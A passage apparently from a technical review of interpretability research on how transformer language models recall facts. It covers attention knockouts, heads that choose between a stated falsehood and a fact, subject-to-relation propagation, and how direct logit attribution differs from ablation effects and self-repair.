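The same study found that languages share some of the heads involved in recall. The researchers identified the five most important heads for each relation in English and disabled them on non-English prompts. Accuracy fell considerably on prompts that the model had previously answered correctly.

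### Early attention in Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether early MLPs are always the main source of information about the subject. The study used 100 correctly answered CounterFact prompts and 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

Their knockout sets the entire attention update at the last subject token to zero for five consecutive layers. They did the same separately for the MLP updates. Unlike blocking attention between two positions, zeroing the attention update removes everything the heads write at that token, whichever positions they read from, and doesn't redistribute attention weight. The intervention also affects a different stage of recall. Zeroing updates at the subject changes the subject's vector, whereas blocking the final token's attention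 to the subject leaves that vector intact but makes it hard for the final token to get information from it.

After each knockout, Choe and colleagues took the model's top 50 tokens and counted how many resembled words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. They measured resemblance with a separate language model and set a similarity threshold of 0.7, which is fairly strict, since "movie" and "cinema" score only 0.68. The measure doesn't test whether the model still recalls the requested attribute. "Rome" and "ancient" could remain among the top tokens for the Colosseum even if "Italy" disappeared.

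In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, zeroing the early MLP updates substantially reduced the share of related tokens. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, zeroing the early attention updates also reduced it substantially. Causal tracing results were consistent with this, since restoring early attention at the last subject token recovered much of the prediction in the Qwen-based models. Choe and colleagues conclude that these models rely more on early attention than on MLPs.

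Another of their tests suggests the opposite. They restored the subject's vector after adding noise to the prompt, but kept the noisy output of either attention or the MLP at the layers where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the recovered probability was lost by keeping each noisy output.

| Model | Attention kept noisy | MLP kept noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
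| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models, and attention has the smallest effect in the two models expected to rely on it most. Choe and colleagues argue that the test understates attention because information can take other routes around a disrupted layer. This is plausible, but zeroing five layers of updates could also damage the model in ways unrelated to the fact. The evidence supports an important role for early attention in Qwen-based models, but I would not conclude that MLPs matter less.

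The results also don't consistently follow model family. LLaMA-3.2-3B lost many related tokens when the researchers zeroed its early attention, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results. In a separate study, Fierro and colleagues found no strong early MLP effect in XGLM, even in English.

The Qwen result might arise because early attention assembles names that span several tokens. Choe and colleagues checked this by repeating the causal tracing on 100 prompts with single-token subjects, and the difference between the families remained. They also compared MLP width, number of heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none of these consistently predicted which component mattered.

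### Heads that choose between a fact and a false statement

Findings about individual heads can also depend on the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), by Ortu, Jin and colleagues, studied prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence without its ending, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". Ortu, Jin and colleagues used about 10,000 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, and compared each head's direct contributions to the two answers.

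GPT-2 small chose the false answer 96% of the time. Two of its heads, L10H7 and L11H10, supplied about 70% of all the head contributions that favoured the fact. They mostly attended to the false answer ("Google") and lowered its logit, rather than reading the fact ("Apple") from the subject. Multiplying their attention to the false answer by five raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised that share from 30% to 50%.

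Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the study in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. They found that GPT-2 small correctly answered only 5,179 of its 10,000 original prompts when the false statement was absent, although the selection should have guaranteed a correct answer to every prompt. After filtering the prompts again, they had 6,098 for GPT-2 small, 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B and 13,120 for a new model, Llama 3.1 8B.

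The main head results held in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. A few heads had most of the influence, they attended to the false answer, and those that favoured the fact did so by suppressing the false answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, only one head, L27H20, stood out, and it favoured the false answer. The researchers separately tried disabling it and strengthening two heads that favoured the fact, but both had only mild effects, with factual answers rising from 15% to 22%. Either the influence is spread over more heads in this model, or direct contributions to the logits don't reveal the heads that matter.

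Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". On the 4,329 prompts that passed their filters, GPT-2 small gave the fact 49.8% of the time without any intervention, compared with 5.0% for the original format. Rewording the prompt therefore had about as much effect as altering the two heads.

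Combining the two changes appears to raise the share of factual answers to 94%, but this excludes more than 1,300 prompts on which the model gave neither answer. The model gave the factual answer on about 64% of all prompts. False answers fell by 1,996, while factual answers rose by only 593. This fits the view that the heads suppress copying rather than supply the fact.

Subject matter also affected the result. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concerned vehicles or computers, and many asked for the maker of a product whose name contains the answer, such as the "Honda Aviator". Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic and found that strengthening the two heads made factual answers the majority in only three categories: vehicles, computers, and internet and telecoms. False answers remained more common in the others. They ran this analysis only on GPT-2 small, so it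 doesn't show how topic affects the heads of larger models.

### What carried over

Searches found no study that used attention knockout on factual recall in a model released in 2026, though one may exist. Among the tests found, the largest model has 14 billion parameters, and the largest model tested by blocking attention between positions has 9 billion.

| Finding | Replicated | Did not replicate, or only partly | No test found | Largest model found |
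|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final token needs the subject in middle or later layers | Mamba, Llama, Mistral, XGLM, EuroLLM, mT5 | No clear failure | Qwen; models released in 2026 | EuroLLM, 9 billion |
| The relation matters in earlier layers than the subject | Early relation effect in Llama 3 and Mistral | Mamba; XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5; no clear order in Llama-3.2-3B | Both definitions of the relation on the same prompts | EuroLLM, 9 billion |
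| Attention layers usually extract the attribute | mT5; XGLM and EuroLLM in English | XGLM and EuroLLM in most other languages | Qwen | EuroLLM, 9 billion |
| Early MLPs are the main source of subject information | Most GPT models, LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | Conflicting results in Qwen-based models and LLaMA-3.2-3B; not found in XGLM | Models above 14 billion parameters | Qwen-2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
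| A few heads decide between a fact and a false statement | GPT-2 small, Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Effect of topic outside GPT-2 small | Llama 3.1 8B |

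## Blocking the relation tokens' attention to the subject

On the landmark prompts, even the part of mixed head L23H22's output that comes from the relation tokens favours the right country, probably because information about the subject has already moved to those tokens. Chughtai and colleagues call this subject-to-relation propagation.

Suppose the vector at a relation token $j$ is $u_j + v_j$, where $u_j$ is what the vector would have been if the token had never read the subject, and $v_j$ is the difference that reading the subject made. With the attention weight and the normalisation held fixed, the head's contribution from that token splits into

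$$\text{DLA}_j(y) = \frac{A_{N,j}}{\sigma}\, w_y \cdot W_O W_V\, u_j + \frac{A_{N,j}}{\sigma}\, w_y \cdot W_O W_V\, v_j$$

DLA gives only the total. To estimate the first term, researchers can rerun the model while blocking the relation tokens' attention to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues did this in an appendix, though they say they did not study propagation rigorously.

### Ranking the answer with and without the block

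The experiment blocked attention to the subject from every relation token except the last. In the Colosseum prompt, "is", "in", "the" and "country" could no longer attend to "The Colosseum", but "of" still could. Blocking "of" as well would have kept all information about the Colosseum from reaching the position where the model makes its prediction.

They then projected the part of each head's output that came from the relation tokens onto the vocabulary and found the rank of the correct attribute, counting from 0. If the rank number rises under the block, the relation tokens promote the correct attribute less relative to other tokens than before, so some of their earlier effect would have depended on attention to the subject.

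The experiment covered six mixed heads with three prompts each. The sport prompts end in "plays the sport of", and the landmark prompts end in "is in the country of".

| Head | Subject | Correct attribute | Rank from subject tokens | Rank from relation tokens, no block | Rank from relation tokens, with block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H15 | Michael Jordan | basketball | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L22H15 | Mike Trout | baseball | 0 | 1 | 3 |
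| L22H15 | Tom Brady | football | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| L17H30 | Michael Jordan | basketball | 23 | 43 | 52 |
| L17H30 | Mike Trout | baseball | 4 | 55 | 139 |
| L17H30 | Tom Brady | football | 7 | 31 | 37 |
| L18H25 | Michael Jordan | basketball | 9 | 58 | 60 |
| L18H25 | Mike Trout | baseball | 277 | 129 | 84 |
| L18H25 | Tom Brady | football | 550 | 102 | 93 |
| L23H22 | The Colosseum | Italy | 0 | 0 | 15 |
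| L23H22 | The Eiffel Tower | France | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L23H22 | The Taj Mahal | India | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L26H8 | The Colosseum | Italy | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| L26H8 | The Eiffel Tower | France | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| L26H8 | The Taj Mahal | India | 22,630 | 22,594 | 25,454 |
| L21H23 | The Colosseum | Italy | 62 | 0 | 77 |
| L21H23 | The Eiffel Tower | France | 33 | 2 | 4 |
| L21H23 | The Taj Mahal | India | 1 | 2 | 2 |

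Two of the subject ranks for L18H25 differ from those elsewhere in the paper, where Mike Trout's is 274 and Tom Brady's is 646. This may be because the column comes from the run with the block. The block can't change the subject's own vectors, but it could change how the final token divides its attention between "Tom" and "Brady".

### Four rows in detail

L21H23 shows the clearest drop. On the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" was the head's top token from the relation tokens without the block, but fell to rank 77 with the block. "Italy" ranked only 62 from the subject tokens, so the relation tokens had been the better source. Earlier heads had probably copied information about the Colosseum into "is in the country", and an MLP at one of those tokens may even have already computed the country. But L21H23 barely changed on the other two landmarks. The paper also doesn't report the head's logit contributions,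 so we don't know how much they changed when "Italy" fell in rank.

With the block, "India" stayed at rank 0 for L23H22 on the Taj Mahal prompt. Without it, the relation tokens added 0.248 to the logit of "India" and 0.223 to that of "Pakistan", its closest competitor. If the block had halved both contributions, "India" would still have come first, so the rank can stay the same even when the contributions fall a lot.

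Some information about the subject must still have affected this head's output after the block, because "France" stayed at rank 0 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and "India" stayed at rank 0 on the other. If the block had removed everything about the landmark, the head should have produced nearly the same list of tokens on both prompts, with the same token first. The result therefore doesn't show that the head works without information about the subject when it reads the relation tokens.

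L18H25 changed in the opposite direction on the Mike Trout prompt, where the block moved "baseball" up from rank 129 to rank 84. The head contributed very little here. Without the block, it added 0.081 logits from the relation to its top token, "Sport", and 0.036 to "baseball", so about 130 tokens lay within 0.045 logits of each other. If they were evenly spaced, moving up 45 places would take a change of about 0.016 logits. A shift that small could easily be a side effect of the block, so it isn't good evidence that reading the subject had made the relation tokens favour "baseball" less.

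The largest change is for L26H8 on the Taj Mahal prompt, where "India" fell from rank 22,594 to rank 25,454. Both ranks are near the middle of a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The head's top token from the relation was "Spanish", with a contribution of only 0.007, and its top token from the subject was "Paris". The head didn't favour "India" even before the block, yet this row accounts for most of the table's average change.

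Small differences can also change the ranking near the top of a list. For L22H15 on the Mike Trout prompt, the relation tokens added 0.610 to "games", 0.603 to "baseball", 0.602 to "players", 0.597 to "Players" and 0.593 to "player". If the others stayed the same, a drop of less than 0.01 for "baseball" could move it from rank 1 to rank 3.

### What the paper says about the result

Chughtai and colleagues write that the DLA from the relation tokens "increases significantly" under the block. They probably meant the rank, since they write in the table's caption that the rank increases. Most of the rank numbers in the table do increase, so the head favours the correct attribute less. Their conclusion also makes sense only if this preference weakened. If blocking attention to the subject had strengthened it, the propagated information would have been lowering the head's preference for the correct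 attribute.

Both statements could be true if the block raised a head's contribution to "Italy" but raised its contributions to other countries by more. But the paper doesn't report contributions under the block, so readers can't check this. The only version of Chughtai and colleagues' preprint, dated 11 February 2024, has no correction.

They also conclude that mixed heads whose specialty closely matches the relation, such as L22H15 for sports and L23H22 for countries, regularly rank the correct attribute first from the subject, and near the top but not first from the relation. The correct attribute does rank first from the subject in five of the six rows. But it ranks near the top without being first from the relation in only three, because with the block in place "basketball", "France" and "India" were all first from the relation too.

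### The path through the final token

If the block covered every layer, "is", "in", "the" and "country" would contain no information about the landmark, because they could attend only to themselves, "Fact:" and the relation words before them. Apart from small effects of its length, the subject could then influence the output only through "of". Chughtai and colleagues don't say which layers they blocked, so an incomplete block could also explain any remaining influence.

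The final token can affect a head's relation contribution in two ways:

- **Through what the head copies.** The head can read "of" itself, which counts as a relation token. In Pythia-2.8b, the subject heads L16H12, L17H2 and L17H17 write countries there in layers 16 and 17, so by layer 23 its vector may already favour "India".
- **Through where the head attends.** Information about the subject at "of" can change the head's query, and so how it divides its attention among the relation words. If some of these words favour France and others favour India, the head's top country could change even though the words themselves contain nothing about the landmark.

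How early this path becomes available probably depends on the model. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that, at the final token, relation information begins to control the prediction 10–16 tested layers (31–44% of the network's depth) before entity information does. Five of the six heads in the table are in layers 18–26 of a 32-layer model, after several of the known subject heads have written to the final token. These five heads could plausibly use this path, though nobody has shown that they do.

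Because the path is open, a row with no change, such as the one for the Taj Mahal, is weak evidence against propagation. A drop is better evidence for propagation, but the block could cause a drop in other ways. When "country" can't attend to "Colosseum", its freed attention weight may go to "Fact:" or to other relation words, which changes the vector at "country" apart from the loss of information. This change may then affect later heads.

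A control block would help separate these explanations. For example, researchers could stop the same relation tokens from attending to "Fact:" and check whether the ranks move as much. Chughtai and colleagues report no such control. They also don't test whether blocking attention to the subject changes the output of heads that shouldn't depend on propagation.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) studies facts that change over time and divides the prompt more cleanly than earlier work. In prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the final token, "for", has its own group, so the relation group contains only "played". In one test, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui removed what selected heads read from the subject, then did the same for random heads in the same layers with contributions of similar size. This comparison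 shows whether the selected heads matter more than others that contribute about as much.

They also ran the same prompt with two different years and, without blocking attention, copied the vector at the last subject token from one run into the other. This raised the logit of the team that was correct for the copied year, lowered the logit of the other year's team, and left the remaining teams' logits almost unchanged.

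The same method could test propagation in the Colosseum prompt. Researchers could replace the vectors at "is in the country" with those from a Taj Mahal run and check whether L21H23 then favoured "India". The final token would still have access to the Colosseum, and the swap itself would not require changing any attention weights. This would show directly whether the earlier relation tokens carry information identifying the country.

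### A similar result in Pythia-6.9b

Chughtai and colleagues describe a stronger case in the larger Pythia-6.9b, where relation heads often favour the right answer. For example, when the relation is "plays the sport of", L26H6 can favour "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attends only to the relation.

They suggest that an earlier head at the word "sport" attends to the player's name and copies several facts about the player, including the right sport. L26H6 then reads many sports from the word "sport" as usual, with an extra contribution to the player's sport.

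To test this, they zeroed all attention from the relation tokens to the subject. L26H6 then boosted a consistent set of sports regardless of the player, and no longer favoured the correct one. It remained the most important relation head by DLA on various sport prompts.

Chughtai and colleagues don't say whether "all attention" included attention from the final token, which affects how informative the result is. If it was included and the block covered every layer, no information about the player could reach the final position. Every head there would have to behave almost identically for Jordan and Beckham, so the experiment could hardly have come out differently. If the final token could still attend to the name, the result would be much stronger evidence for propagation, because L26H6 would have lost its preference while another source of subject information remained available.

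They also don't report how many players they tested, the ranks or logits before and after the block, or how the block affected the model's final answer. They don't identify the head that would copy information from the player's name to "sport". The result makes propagation in the larger model plausible, but it doesn't show how often propagation happens or how much of the final prediction depends on it.

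### How much the relation tokens carry in other models

Geva and colleagues blocked only connections that end at the final token, so their knockout didn't test whether information moves from the subject to the relation tokens. They did compare how much subject information appeared at different positions. In the later layers of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, close to 50% of the top tokens at the last subject position were related to the subject, but the share was much lower at the next position.

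This suggests that the next token doesn't receive a full copy of the subject's attributes. But in the Colosseum prompt that token is "is", and the model has to predict "in" from it, so the top tokens at that position may mostly concern grammar. The model is also less likely to need facts about the landmark at "is" than at "country". A test of propagation would have to examine the word that identifies the relation.

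In their study of facts that change over time, Niwa and colleagues blocked the relation tokens from attending to the year. This had little effect on the probability of the right answer in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probability dropped clearly when they blocked the subject tokens from attending to the year in the early to middle layers, or the final token from attending to it from the middle layers onwards.

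The relation tokens therefore don't seem to be an important route for information about the year. They might still be important for information about the subject, which this test didn't block. Niwa and colleagues also measured the model's final prediction, whereas Chughtai and colleagues measured one part of a single head's output. Propagation could considerably change L21H23's output but have little effect on the answer if other heads bring the same information directly from the subject.

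Word order is another reason to doubt that propagation is essential. In "The headquarter of WWE is in", "headquarter" comes before "WWE", so the vector at "headquarter" can't contain anything about the company, yet models still complete such prompts correctly. The words "is" and "in" come after the subject and could carry information about it. Comparing the two word orders for the same facts would show whether heads such as L21H23 need the relation word to attend to the subject.

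### An account centred on the last relation token

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Also Knows*, argue that research on factual recall has focused too much on the subject. They repeated causal tracing on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, but added noise to the relation tokens instead of the subject. They then restored individual attention and MLP outputs from the run without noise to see which recovered the original answer.

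Restoring outputs at the last relation token had by far the largest effect. The important MLP outputs extended from the early to the middle-late layers. Relation words before the subject, such as "The mother tongue language of", had little effect. The trends were similar in GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Liu and colleagues also listed the top 50 tokens at the last relation token in each layer and counted how many were possible answers for the relation, such as countries for citizenship. The share of possible answers increased up to the middle-late layers, and cancelling the MLP outputs reduced it more than cancelling the attention outputs. The researchers conclude that the model first gathers candidate answers at this position and then extracts the right one.

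This reverses the emphasis of the three-step account, which starts from facts about the subject. The two accounts are compatible if recall is additive, meaning that the model combines both sets of candidates and gives the answer they share a higher score.

The last relation token in these prompts is also the final token, such as "of" in "Marco Reus is a citizen of". The block in Pythia-2.8b did not cover this position. A large effect there is partly expected, because the model predicts the answer from that position. The result doesn't show that earlier relation words such as "citizen" carry information about Marco Reus.

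Editing experiments provide some separate evidence. An existing method edited an MLP at the last subject token to change Marco Reus's citizenship to Britain, but unrelated facts about him also shifted towards Britain. Liu and colleagues instead edited an MLP at the last relation token. This alone risked changing other people's citizenship, so they added a term that made the vectors for different subjects easier to tell apart. Their method did more than 30% better than earlier ones on a test of whether other facts about the edited subject stayed the same.

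One would expect this pattern if the vector at the last subject token contains many facts about one person, while the vector at the last relation token represents much the same relation for many people. But Chughtai and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that successfully editing a fact at a layer may not reliably show that the model stores it there.

### A construction in which the relation token receives every answer

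*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) shows theoretically how a transformer could use propagation for all of its recall. The prompts have one subject token followed by one relation token. The construction represents each subject as a stack of vectors, with one block for its answer under each relation, and gives each relation a binary code.

In one of their constructions, attention in the first layer copies the subject's entire stack into the relation token. Each later layer checks one digit of the relation's code and removes the answers whose codes have a different digit. If $P_\ell$ selects the blocks to remove at layer $\ell$, the stack at the relation token changes according to

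$$s^{\ell} = (I - P_\ell)\, s^{\ell-1}$$

Each filtering layer has two heads, one for each possible digit. One head reads the relation token's own vector and subtracts the unwanted answers. The other attends to a token at the start of the sequence, whose vector adds nothing to the stack.

The table applies this to four relations for the Colosseum when the prompt asks for its country.

| Relation | Code | After copying | After the first filter | After the second filter |
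|---|---|---|---|---|
| country | + + | Italy | Italy | Italy |
| city | + − | Rome | Rome | removed |
| continent | − + | Europe | removed | removed |
| material | − − | stone | removed | removed |

The number of layers grows slowly with the number of relations because each filter halves the remaining answers. Four relations require two filtering layers and sixteen require four. Both also require the layer that copies the stack.

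DLA by source token would be misleading for this model. The filtering heads read only from the relation token, so the method would attribute their contributions to the relation. But the heads subtract "Rome" when the subject is the Colosseum and "Paris" when it is the Eiffel Tower, so their contributions also depend on the subject. Blocking the relation token's attention to the subject in the first layer would leave these heads with nothing to filter.

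The construction proves that such a mechanism is possible, but not that language models learn it. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a simpler one-layer model on 4,096 artificial subjects. An MLP determined the answer, and in the main experiments they fixed the attention so that the relation token always received the subject's vector. The model therefore didn't have to learn propagation, although they report similar results with learned attention.

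When these models were too small to store every fact, they often gave an answer that belonged to the right subject but to another relation. With sixteen relations and vectors of 24 to 48 numbers, such answers made up 78–84% of the errors, compared with about 0.4% if wrong answers were random. In the Colosseum prompt, the equivalent mistake would be answering "Rome" instead of "Italy". Ravfogel and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether factual errors in pretrained models arise in the same way.

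They did examine pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, but only at the subject. Linear probes could recover many attributes from the subject's vectors, most accurately in the middle and later layers. This supports the idea that the subject's vector holds several answers at once, but it doesn't show whether those answers move to the relation tokens.

Similar probes at "country" could test this in the Colosseum prompt. If they recovered the city and building material as well as the country, the relation word would have received a broad set of facts about the landmark. If they recovered only "Italy", the model would more likely have selected the answer before or while writing it to that position. Chughtai and colleagues' explanation of L26H6 implies the first result, because they assume that other facts about the player move to "sport" along with the correct sport.

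## Attribution compared with the effect of removing a head

An ablation removes a component during a run. Ablating a head that adds 3 to the logit of "Italy" often lowers that logit by less than 3, and sometimes raises it. The effect can differ from the head's DLA because the final normalisation changes, because later components change their outputs in response, or because later layers would have erased the head's output anyway.

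### One head measured in three ways

Suppose "Italy" has a logit of 8, a head's DLA for it is 3, and the scale of the final normalisation, $\sigma$, is 2. Ignoring the constant bias, the residual stream's dot product with the column for "Italy" is 16, and the head contributes 6 of that.

To measure the direct effect, researchers subtract the head's output after the last layer, so no other component's output changes. The dot product falls to 10. The stream vector also becomes a little shorter, so suppose $\sigma$ falls to 1.9. The logit is then 10 / 1.9, or about 5.26.

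Researchers measure the total effect by removing the head's output where the head writes it and rerunning everything that follows. Suppose one later head now adds 2 more to the dot product, and another, which had been lowering the logit for "Italy", subtracts 1.3 less. The dot product is then 13.3 and, if $\sigma$ stays at 1.9, the logit is 7.

| Measure | What researchers change | Logit of "Italy" afterwards | Size of the effect |
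|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | Nothing | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| Direct effect | The residual stream after the last layer | 5.26 | 2.74 |
| Total effect | The head's output, with later layers free to respond | 7.00 | 1.00 |

The total effect can also be larger than the DLA. An early head may add nothing directly to the "Italy" logit but supply information that many later heads depend on.

Papers use "direct effect" for both of the first two rows. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) hold $\sigma$ fixed, so their direct effect is the DLA of 3. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) recalculates $\sigma$. Below, "direct effect" has this second meaning.

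### The error from LayerNorm

The difference between DLA and the direct effect depends on how much $\sigma$ changes. If $z$ is the token's logit without the bias, $d$ is the head's DLA and $\sigma'$ is the scale after the removal, then

$$\text{DLA} - \text{direct effect} = \Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\Big)(z - d)$$

In the example, the error is about 0.053 times 5, or 0.26. The second factor is the part of the logit that did not come from the head, so the error can be much larger than the head's own contribution. Suppose a head adds 0.05 to a logit, the rest of the model adds 15, and removing the head lowers $\sigma$ by 1%. The error is then about 0.15, and removing the head raises the logit by 0.10.

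Baroni and colleagues measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens of ordinary text and looked at the logit of the correct next token. Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the two quantities, divided by the average absolute direct effect:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i |\text{DLA}_i - \text{DE}_i|}{\sum_i |\text{DE}_i|} \times 100\%$$

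Suppose two heads have direct effects of 2 and 0.1, and DLAs of 2.2 and 0.2. The differences between DLA and direct effect add up to 0.3, an error of 14% relative to the total direct effect of 2.1, even though the weaker head's DLA is twice its direct effect.

For GPT-2 small the error was 49.07% (95% confidence interval 29.92% to 66.10%), so the typical discrepancy was about half the size of the typical direct effect. This is an average over all heads, including the many that contribute little, and the DLA of any one head may be off by more or less than half. Recall studies mostly report the heads with the largest DLA, for which the relative error is probably smaller. The formula also doesn't subtract the average over the vocabulary, so some of the error may be a shift shared by all tokens, which would not affect the prediction.

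The researchers then removed LayerNorm from the model by replacing $\sigma$ with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and continuing training after each replacement so that the model could adapt. The error in the resulting model was necessarily 0%, because a constant $\sigma$ makes the first factor in the formula above zero. A control model that kept its LayerNorm and received the same amount of extra training had an error of 57.85%, so the extra training alone did not improve the match.

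Removing LayerNorm worsened performance only slightly, with a loss of 3.08 on held-out text compared with 3.01 for the control. But the models without LayerNorm were overconfident, and their vectors at the first token were no longer unusually long. An exact attribution in such a model may therefore describe a slightly different computation from the one in the original.

The same study includes components that matter only through $\sigma$. In GPT-2 Medium, three neurons in the last MLP layer change all logits by about the same amount, so their mean-centred DLA should be close to zero. But fixing each neuron's input at its average raised the original model's loss. This is because the neurons adjust the scale of the residual stream, and with it the model's confidence. Fixing the inputs had no effect on the loss of the version without LayerNorm.

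Without LayerNorm, DLA matches the direct effect but can still differ from the total effect. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how replacing an internal vector would change the output, including through its effects on later layers. Removing LayerNorm did not make these estimates more accurate, so the remaining errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the model.

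### Self-repair after an ablation

Wang and colleagues first noticed self-repair in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, and called it backup behaviour. McGrath and colleagues then found it in factual recall. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, and measured how each layer affected the logit of the model's top token. To measure the total effect, they replaced a layer's output at the final token with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

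For most prompts and layers, the effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct logit attribution (DLA). It was expected to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers.

To find out why, they recalculated the DLA of every layer during the ablated run. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer than it had in the normal run, while the contributions of other attention layers barely changed. Several later MLPs that had lowered the answer's logit now lowered it less. Both changes made up for part of the loss. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, though they note that sometimes only one layer becomes more important.

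The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout would have been an obvious explanation because it trains a network to work with parts missing.

Rushing and Nanda extended the test to single heads and ordinary text. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DLA}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value after the ablation minus the value before. If a head has a DLA of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. In the example with "Italy", it is −1 − (−3), or 2.

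"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports the results of ablating each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens and repeating the test on other models. Ablating many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair, in which other components compensate for the missing head. The repair usually restored only part of the lost logit, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the loss, so the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. For one head in Pythia-410M, direct logit attribution and the effect of ablation showed no clear correlation, even though the head made substantial direct contributions.

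Self-repair is difficult to correct for because Rushing and Nanda's results show that later components do not restore a constant fraction of a loss. If they always restored 70%, for example, researchers could divide the measured effect by 0.3.

Some repair occurred even when the removed head was in the last layer. This repair comes from the final normalisation. No later layer exists to respond, and the last layer's MLP can't respond either, because the Pythia models run attention and the MLP of a layer in parallel. A head that supports the right answer tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing its output shortens the stream, and dividing by a smaller $\sigma$ amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

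### What the repair consists of

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair exactly among its sources. They again used prompts like the one with Mary and John, so their numbers concern finding a name in the prompt rather than recalling a fact. They measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, and ablated retrieval heads, which attend to the correct name and raise its logit. Their accounting is

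$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the ablation removes, and $H$ is the loss that remains at the output. $R$ is the change in copy-suppression heads, which attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. When the retrieval heads stop promoting that name, the copy-suppression heads have less to suppress. $B$ is the combined change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the new normalisation scale.

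In the "Italy" example, the ablation removes 3 logits. At the original scale, the head that subtracts less restores 0.65 and the head that adds more restores 1. The new scale restores another 0.35, which leaves a net loss of 1 logit.

When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten retrieval heads with the largest DLA in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this and the other components for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. That is about 14% of the total, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. A change of scale multiplies any measure by the same factor, so it usually changes the gap between two names' logits less than the full logit of the correct name, which tends to be larger.

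In the normal run, the copy-suppression heads lowered the correct name's advantage by 0.41 logits. Their weaker suppression restored 0.32 logits, about three quarters of what would have been restored if they had stopped suppressing the name entirely. The other components could still contribute more, and when the researchers ablated twenty or more heads, those components contributed at least twice as much as the weaker suppression did.

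The next experiment compared six Pythia models, including the 2.8-billion-parameter model that Chughtai and colleagues studied. The researchers removed a similar direct contribution from each model and measured the loss on 2,000 new prompts. They then repeated the ablation with the heads that had responded most fixed at their normal outputs.

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Loss, all components free to respond | Loss, backup heads held | Loss, backup and suppression heads held |
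|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, ablating the retrieval heads slightly increased the correct name's advantage, so someone who relied on ablation alone could conclude that the heads were useless or harmful. In the three largest models, ablation reduced the advantage by 54–68% of the contribution it removed.

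The larger models do respond appreciably to the ablation, but many of the responses probably cancel in the total. In the 2.8B model, holding both groups of heads at their normal outputs raised the loss from 0.48 to 1.77, about twice the direct contribution removed. The loss can exceed the direct contribution because the held heads also affect later components, and because the ablation silenced the retrieval heads at every position in the prompt, not only at the final token.

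These results are a reason to doubt that findings about self-repair in small models carry over to large ones. They don't show how much self-repair would occur in Pythia-2.8b during factual recall, where the model has no name in the prompt to copy and other heads may matter.

### Repair within a single head

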